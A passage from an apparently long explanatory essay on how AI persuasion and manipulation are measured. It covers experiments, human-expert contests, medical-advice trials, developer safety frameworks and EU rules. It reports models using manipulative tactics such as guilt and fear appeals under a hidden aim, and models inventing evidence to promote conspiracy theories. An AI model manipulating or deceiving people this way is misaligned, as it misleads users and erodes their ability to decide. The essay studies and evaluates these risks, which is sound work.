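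A commercial version would be harder to build because the tags came from the agent's own plan. Before each reply, the agent chose which tactic to use, if any, and the interface showed this choice to the participant. Smith and colleagues had also tried having a language model detect the tactics from the text. The model's agreement (kappa) with two of the researchers was at most 0.106, and the researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.352 to 0.486.

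### Why count tactics at all

One reason to count manipulative tactics, even though the counts predict effects so poorly, is that manipulation may be wrong even when it fails. Someone who tries to frighten a friend into lending money has treated the friend badly whether or not the friend lends it. A company that knowingly releases a manipulative chatbot can wrong people in this way, even if the model itself can't because it has no intentions.

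This argument supports counting only tactics that are manipulative. A warning about a real danger gives people a reason to be afraid, so a judge that labels it an appeal to fear is counting something useful as a harm. Judges and people both struggle with borderline cases, so a count that includes many such cases is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Developers can also check a model's replies for manipulative wording before anyone outside the company has used it, while measuring whether it succeeds in manipulating people requires people to talk to it. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a model is capable of it, so experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues have to use mild outcomes, such as participants giving up part of a bonus. Researchers can still count manipulative tactics in conversations where a trial would be too dangerous, such as those about suicide.

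But counting tactics without people means simulating the users, which can distort the rates. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participants in the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one tactic in 64.5 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 22.3 per cent when given only the hidden aim. Both rates were more than twice as high as with real people. The researchers attribute this to real and simulated participants behaving differently. They also note that simulation allowed them to prompt the model more adversarially than would have been acceptable with real people, so differences in the prompts may have contributed. The order of the two conditions was the same as with real people, so simulation may be more useful for comparing prompts than for estimating how often real users will encounter manipulation.

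*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that manipulation rates varied widely between prompts and scenarios, and that the most extreme rates required prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation, which are unusual in real products. The ranking of models also changed from task to task. A developer that wants to know how often its chatbot will manipulate people who ask about their savings therefore has to test it on questions about savings, using the product's actual prompt.

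## Accuracy, framing and what readers conclude

A model that never appeals to guilt or invents a deadline can still leave people believing something false. People sometimes believe false text and sometimes give wrong answers after reading correct text, so the accuracy of a text doesn't determine the accuracy of its readers' beliefs.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The first experiments on chatbots and conspiracy theories had a model argue only against the theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, in which models argued for theories as well as against them. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked to a model that was randomly assigned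 to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

These are the average changes in confidence. Except in the third experiment, the prompts allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Experiment | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
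| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the models promoted theories about as effectively as they argued against them. There was no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated. The main result doesn't depend on one, because any general drift in opinion would cancel out of the difference between the two groups, which grew by 25.7 points in the first experiment. But drift would affect the comparison between promoting a theory and arguing against it. If everyone's confidence would have risen by one point anyway, the effects in the first experiment would be 12.6 points for the theory and 13.1 against it, which reverses their order.

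Arguing against a theory produced large changes more often than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, and 7 per cent when it argued for it. The scale may explain part of this gap, because the average participant started at 55 and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

Participants in the first experiment also thought the model promoting the theory had stronger arguments (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model arguing against it) and was about equally unbiased. However, when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments, the model arguing against the theory got better ratings, so it's unclear which one people generally prefer.

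Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. When arguing for a theory in the fourth experiment, Claude made false claims 41 per cent of the time, Grok 82 per cent and Gemini 89 per cent, yet Claude had the largest average effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that false claims are often a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

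### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Of the claims that supported the theory, 5.9 per cent were false, down from 22.8 per cent in the second experiment. The model became much worse at promoting theories, but was still about as good at arguing against them.

The instruction worked in two ways. The model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's confidence in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, the model did promote the theory, but less effectively. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the first group of conversations accounts for just over half of the lost effect and the second for the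 rest.

The two samples in this comparison were recruited separately, and participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average. Age probably doesn't explain the result, since the effect of arguing against the theories barely changed and Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and susceptibility.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the instruction. In the fourth experiment, it tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where its prompt told it to. People who talked to it under that prompt became 14.0 points less confident in the theory, so a forecast based on the prompt alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

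### Corrections, and what people told others

Everyone who talked to a model promoting a theory then read a notice that the model might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below that level.

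This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript of the first conversation. Few people who read something false online get a correction like that. Participants had also just confirmed they understood that they had probably read false claims, and some may have been embarrassed to say they still believed them.

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After a model argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was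 statistically significant.

The three models had changed private belief by similar amounts in both directions, so belief alone can't explain the gap. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims that might be false when others will see them. If so, a text can mislead its readers without spreading much further. But participants only said what they would share, which is only a rough guide to what they would actually post.

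### When right answers earn money

People might resist false arguments better if they had something to lose by being wrong. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

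People who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. This table shows the share of right answers among people who had a persuader:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. Whether its honest or dishonest advice had the larger effect depends on the comparison. In percentage points, dishonest advice did, lowering accuracy by 15.1 points while honest advice raised it by 12.2. But people working alone got only 29.8 per cent of the questions wrong, which left less room for improvement than for harm. Honest advice eliminated about 41 per cent of the errors they would have made, while dishonest advice led them to get wrong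 about 22 per cent of the questions they would have got right.

The quiz takers also followed Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on. The rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while the rate for right advice didn't fall significantly. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount a persuader they had caught arguing for a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and it might be harder to notice when a current one argues for a wrong answer.

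### True statements that mislead

Suppose a medicine raises the yearly risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A model could describe this in either of two sentences:

> This medicine doubles your risk of a blood clot.

> If 10,000 people take this medicine for a year, one more of them will have a blood clot.

Both are true. The first uses the relative risk and the second the absolute increase:

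relative risk = 2/10,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = 2

absolute increase = 2/10,000 − 1/10,000 = 1/10,000

The first sentence misleads because it leaves out the starting risk, which readers then have to guess. Someone who guesses 1 in 100 will conclude that the medicine causes one extra clot for every 100 people, a hundred times the real number. Omitting other facts could mislead readers further. If the medicine also prevents 30 strokes for every 10,000 people, a paragraph about clots alone would pass a fact-check but could put off a patient who would benefit from the medicine.

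The conspiracy experiments suggest that models can mislead in this way. Even when instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o raised confidence in the theories by 4.6 points. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised it by 11.5 points, close to the overall average. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Most of these conversations also contained some false claims, and accuracy was not randomised, so the figures don't isolate the effect of true claims.

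The best evidence of the damage that true statements can do comes from Facebook posts about Covid-19 vaccines, which people shared before chatbots were common. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links had affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American users. They measured the effects of some posts in experiments with 18,725 people, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the rest. Their definition of impact combines how many people see a post with how much it persuades them:

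impact = number of views × average effect per view

In an example with invented numbers, a false post that lowers intentions by 2 points and gets 100,000 views has an impact of 200,000. A factual but alarming story that lowers intentions by half a point and gets 10 million views has an impact of 5 million, which is 25 times as much.

Allen and colleagues estimate that unflagged Facebook posts encouraging scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the total impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false, although the flagged posts did more harm per view. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. More than 50 million people saw it, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined.

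The headline was accurate, but it may lead readers to assume that the vaccine caused the death. If 1 in 1,000 people of working age die each year, about 38 in every million will die in any fortnight, whether or not they have just had a vaccine. A story about one such death can't show that the vaccine is dangerous.

The ratio of 46 depends on assuming that a post has a similar effect in an experiment and in a Facebook feed, where people may scroll past it. This assumption matters more for the estimate of total harm than for the comparison between the two kinds of post, because inattention would reduce the effects of both.

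According to VaccineNation, the study also found that the best predictor of a story's effect on intentions was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. So the text could help predict its effects, but researchers had to measure what it implied as well as whether its claims were true.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Most experiments on persuasion tell the model which side to take. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ordinary answers also shift opinion. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests over minority representation. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote one version without political instructions, one with a liberal slant and one with a conservative slant. All were factually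 accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary by GPT-4o | Difference from Wikipedia (scale points) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No political instructions | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal slant | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative slant | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries moved opinion about as far as the deliberately conservative ones, but in the opposite direction. The shift would be about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This result is fragile, because the ordinary summaries had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when Shu and colleagues analyzed each group separately. The comparison also can't show which text was neutral, since the same gap would appear if GPT-4o had been balanced and Wikipedia had leaned right.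 Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to frame a range of similar events in a liberal way, but they measured effects on readers for only two.

A stronger slant can have larger effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about four disputed health topics. Compared with a page that had no AI summary, a summary stressing benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and one stressing harms made them 0.27 less favourable. The summary stressing harms also reduced support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, while the one stressing benefits had no clear effect on it. The researchers chose each summary's slant, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries are slanted.

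Evidence about real summaries is mixed. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models framed their summaries more often than human writers did, even on science and public health. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26 per cent of cases.

In contrast, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries were less slanted overall than the original articles. The researchers collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. About 31 per cent of articles with an ideological slant got a more neutral summary, and only 2.6 per cent of neutral articles got a slanted one. On average, the article supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted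 2.5 per cent. The rest contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

These findings can all be right. A summary can be less slanted than its source but more slanted than one a person would have written, and sentiment can change because a model toned down an angry article.

Toning down individual articles can also change the overall balance of opinion. The browsers neutralised 41.2 per cent of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6 per cent of those that were hostile to them. The sample had 4,203 hostile articles and 835 favourable ones, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Among those that kept their slant when summarised, the ratio was about 6.6 to 1, ignoring the few neutral articles whose summaries gained a slant. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the original articles expressed their views rather than from political bias in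 the models. Either way, someone who read only the summaries would get a different mix of opinion. The study did not test readers, so it is unknown whether this would affect what they believe.

### Correct advice that people didn't use

The opposite problem occurs when a model can give the right answer but the user doesn't end up with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine that they had the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

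The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table traces how often a relevant condition came up at each stage, averaging the three models in the first two rows:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
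|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 68.6% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The participants who used a model did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. That implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included a relevant condition.

The figure fell by about 26 percentage points between the first two stages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

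At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

The scoring may exaggerate these losses because it favours longer lists. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. The scores for choosing a course of action don't have this problem, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone chose the best course 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them, which was about the same as the control group.

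Tests without people didn't predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions even where the people using them scored below 20. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

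The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms, which could reduce the first loss. But the models in the trial could already name a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. Measuring how much of the gap remains would require a new trial with real users.

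### Knowing when to believe the model

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

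Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Someone who judged the models realistically on ordinary questions would have been too confident on these. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length themselves.

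The study assesses readers' confidence on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given a 70 per cent chance of being right are right about 70 per cent of the time. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Readers did worse on both than the models' own internal probabilities. They improved on both when the explanations opened with wording that matched those probabilities, such as an expression of doubt when the probability was low.

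Even a reader who knew exactly how confident a model was in each answer would believe some wrong answers and reject some right ones, because that confidence is an imperfect guide to which answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence separates right from wrong factual answers. The usual measure is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Typical values are between 0.70 and 0.85. In one example, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of its right ones.

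### Scoring beliefs against the facts

To find out whether a text leaves its readers better informed, researchers have to compare their beliefs with the facts.

Suppose residents of Norbridge read one of three texts about the car-free street, then say how likely each of ten statements about it is to be true. Six of the statements are true. The squared error for one statement is

(stated probability − truth)²

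where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The average over all the statements is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of statements that are true.

| Text | Belief in true statements | Belief in false statements | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control text | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Confident leaflet | 90% | 90% | +30 points | 0.33 |
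| Careful leaflet | 80% | 30% | 0 | 0.06 |

The confident leaflet increases belief in the true statements the most, so a study that asked only about those statements would rank it first. But it leaves readers worse informed than the control text does, as measured by the Brier score. A study that measured only overconfidence would miss the benefit of the careful leaflet, because that leaflet's readers and the control group both have the right average confidence. A stricter calibration test, which checks each level of confidence separately, would show that the careful leaflet's readers are too cautious, since everything they thought 80 per cent likely was true.

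In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no clear effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

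The arithmetic shows why more reliance may hardly improve accuracy. With two possible answers,

change in accuracy = a × x − (1 − a) × y

where a is the share of predictions that are right, x is the increase in how often people follow right predictions, and y is the increase for wrong ones. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time and both increases are 5 points, accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment with 40 people in each group could easily miss. A more accurate model would turn the same increase in reliance into a larger gain, and a model that was wrong more often than right would turn it into a loss.

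These measures need questions with known answers. Researchers can't score an opinion about whether strikes are appropriate, but they can ask readers about the facts behind it. For the medicine that doubles the risk of a clot, they could give each description to a different group and ask how many extra clots to expect among 10,000 people. The right answer is 1, so each group's errors would show how badly its description misleads, even though a fact-checker would rate both descriptions accurate.

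## What a capability statement says about effects

Developers and evaluators often summarize experiments like these with a statement about what a model can do, such as "the model is more persuasive than experts". Suppose Norbridge council reads this and wonders whether to replace its canvassers with a chatbot. It would need to know which model and prompt the researchers used, who the readers and experts were, what they measured, and in what setting.

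Any of these can change the answer. Prompting GPT-5 for facts, for example, made it less persuasive. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, people found a language model's advice more convincing than human advice but gave no more to charity.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

The best evidence that models out-persuade experts comes from a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues, who first published the study in June 2026, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, on three scales from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten rounds of typed messages with a model or a human persuader, without being told which, and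 rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders were much stronger than those in most earlier studies. Besides 132 ordinary people, they included 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

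| Human persuaders | Their effect relative to control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 95 per cent interval for each lead extends about 1.5 points either way. The leads also depend a little on the analysis. Pooling the first two experiments puts the lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points instead of 4.6. Under either analysis, the size of the lead depends heavily on the opponent, since the AI's lead over ordinary people was about twice its lead over coached debaters.

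The best individual persuader scored an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. That estimate is shrunk towards the group average, which lowers the top scores. Without shrinkage, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were equally good.

The AI's lead was also larger among people who began fairly opposed to the proposal (8.7 points) than among those who began fairly favourable (3.7 points), perhaps because the second group's support had less room to increase.

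"Expert" needs some qualification too. Debaters train to impress judges and canvassers usually work face to face, but here they had to type to strangers. The software stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI-written text out of their messages but may also have slowed them down.

### The AI at human speed

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The models started to reply in under a second and wrote 294 words. The experiment limited the number of turns, so a model could present over five times as much text as a debater in a conversation.

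In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect on opinion rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

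Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that had to write like the debaters, with messages of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

This is strong evidence that the AI's lead came from writing more and faster, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions. It doesn't separate the effects of length and speed, or isolate the effect of facts, although the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. But there were few groups, and those that made more claims usually wrote more as well, the same problem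 as with the four Norbridge drafts. People's ratings do support the explanation based on facts, because the restriction lowered ratings for strong arguments and for learning something by about 12 points each, compared with about 7 for feeling understood.

The tie means that the format matters to the council. The chatbot's lead over human experts is relevant if it would write long replies on a website, but the study gives little reason to expect it to beat a well-prepared person if it would exchange short text messages with residents.

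### Donations, and what the study supports

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. In the latest version of the paper, the model was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

An earlier version put the ratio at nearly three, estimating that the model raised donations by 17.2 pence relative to a control conversation and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. That ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' interval ran from about 0 to 12.8 pence, so the denominator could be close to zero. The difference between the model and the canvassers was more certain, at 10.8 pence in that version (6.4 to 15.1).

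The donation result comes from one model with one prompt, which told the model to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Participants were also giving away a small bonus they had just earned. In September 2026, a median of four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another £1 and could no longer detect an effect on donations.

The model that most changes people's opinions may not be the most effective at changing what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

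The evidence supports a statement such as this: "Current models changed opinions on ten British policies by about 4 to 8 points more than human persuaders did, measured immediately after typed conversations with paid strangers. The models were told to lead with facts and were free to write long replies." A similar statement about donations would name Claude Opus 4.6, the canvassers and the £1 bonus. Neither statement covers spoken conversation, voting, or persuaders whom people already know and trust. Both also leave out accuracy, although some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less so.

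### From fears about GPT-2 to a word game

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, partly because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles and fake social media posts. This forecast wasn't based on any measurement of readers. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it cited a survey in which people gave the model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. That score doesn't show whether the text changed anyone's beliefs.

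In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from new models. Under that version, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each from "low" to "critical". In one of its 2024 tests, OpenAI compared models with humans on perceived persuasiveness by having people rate both models' and humans' replies to Reddit posts.

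The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also have been impossible with the tools available in 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also lists capabilities that it studies even though they don't meet the criteria. Persuasion isn't on that list either, although "social engineering attacks" appear there as one part of long-range autonomy.

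thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. He found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

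The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because beliefs tend to change slowly and can change back. OpenAI could therefore drop the category without any evidence that its models had become less persuasive, so the change is not a finding about their effects. The 2025 framework still matters because OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in a separate document, published in May, on how it meets European and Californian rules.

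Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025, and kept it in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and so could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means relative to a world without generative AI, so whether a model outperforms human experts does not determine whether it reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says that it may change substantially.

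Testing a model against this threshold requires measuring changes in belief and behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such a test with 610 people in Britain, designed much like Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies. Of these, 189 read flashcards, and the rest talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use.

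Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. A study with a few hundred people per group could easily miss an improvement of several percentage points, so this result is stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a small one. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was well below the threshold.

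The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, February 2026) gives one number for the model's effect on beliefs, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 relative to a baseline without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Depending on the baseline, this could mean that the share of people who change their belief rises from 5 to 16 per cent, or from 50 to 78 per cent. The card doesn't give the baseline rate or the alert level that the model stayed below. The maximum of several results also tends to overstate the typical effect.

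xAI, the developer of Grok, used a test with no readers at all. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assesses "harmful manipulation" with a game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. It may not use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a small version of Grok 3, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model didn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

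This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Tricking a small model into saying a word is different from changing a person's beliefs. Grok 4.20 was also one of the models Hackenburg and colleagues used in their contests with human experts. A low score in MakeMeSay evidently doesn't mean that a model is bad at persuading people.

### Two European definitions of manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

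No single measurement can establish all of this. Coders or a model judge can look for the techniques in the text. Testing whether people made a decision they "would not otherwise have taken" requires a randomised experiment with a control group, measuring decisions instead of beliefs. Further evidence is needed to show harm, or to show that the techniques impaired people's ability to decide, such as by leaving them without an understanding of the relevant facts. Because an aim can count as well as an effect, a company's prompts and design documents may also be relevant.

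A system can therefore be very persuasive without breaking this rule. A chatbot that moved opinions by 13 points with accurate, relevant facts would probably have used no banned technique. One that used guilt on everyone but changed no decisions might also fall outside the ban, even though a count of its tactics would look alarming.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical and other weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers models that make it possible to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It gives particular attention to multi-turn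 conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. One developer's framework, available from the AI evaluator METR (2025), lists the same four as its primary risks.

Under this definition, a change in belief can matter even if nobody acts on it. Developers therefore need experiments that measure belief after whole conversations, with and without personalised targeting. They also need an estimate of how many people, or which decision-makers, someone could reach with the model. Ratings of single messages can't measure either the change in belief or the reach.

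Both definitions also depend on the word "distortion", and distortion is harder to measure than a change in belief. Researchers can score beliefs about facts for accuracy, but to judge whether a model distorted someone's view on keeping the monarchy, they would have to examine how the model argued and what it left out.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that safety evaluations should cover three levels: capability, or what a model produces in a test; human interaction, or what happens when people use it; and its impact on wider systems, such as society and the economy. Their main argument was that context helps determine whether a capability causes harm, so tests of the model alone can't establish that it is safe. They found that most existing evaluations covered only the first level.

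Later evidence supports them. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, the models did far better alone than people did when using them. In persuasion, MakeMeSay belongs to the first level, and the Gemini 3 Pro experiments and those by Hackenburg and colleagues belong to the second. The effect of chatbots on an election would belong to the third.

Developers can reply that they have to decide whether to release a model before it has any effect on society. Google DeepMind deals with this by setting alert levels below its critical thresholds. If a model stays under the alert level, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the threshold. The tests only have to give warning early enough, not predict what will happen to society. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe safety evaluation as a critical but developing field.

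This is a good reason not to demand evidence of social impact before release, but it doesn't justify skipping experiments with people. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 610 participants, which any company that can train a leading model can afford to do. Companies can monitor wider effects after release, and Google DeepMind's framework allows it to revise its risk assessments in response. That approach suits persuasion better than biological weapons, because influence usually builds up over many conversations and a company can change the model in the meantime. Elections are an exception, because they can't be rerun if monitoring later shows that a chatbot affected the result.

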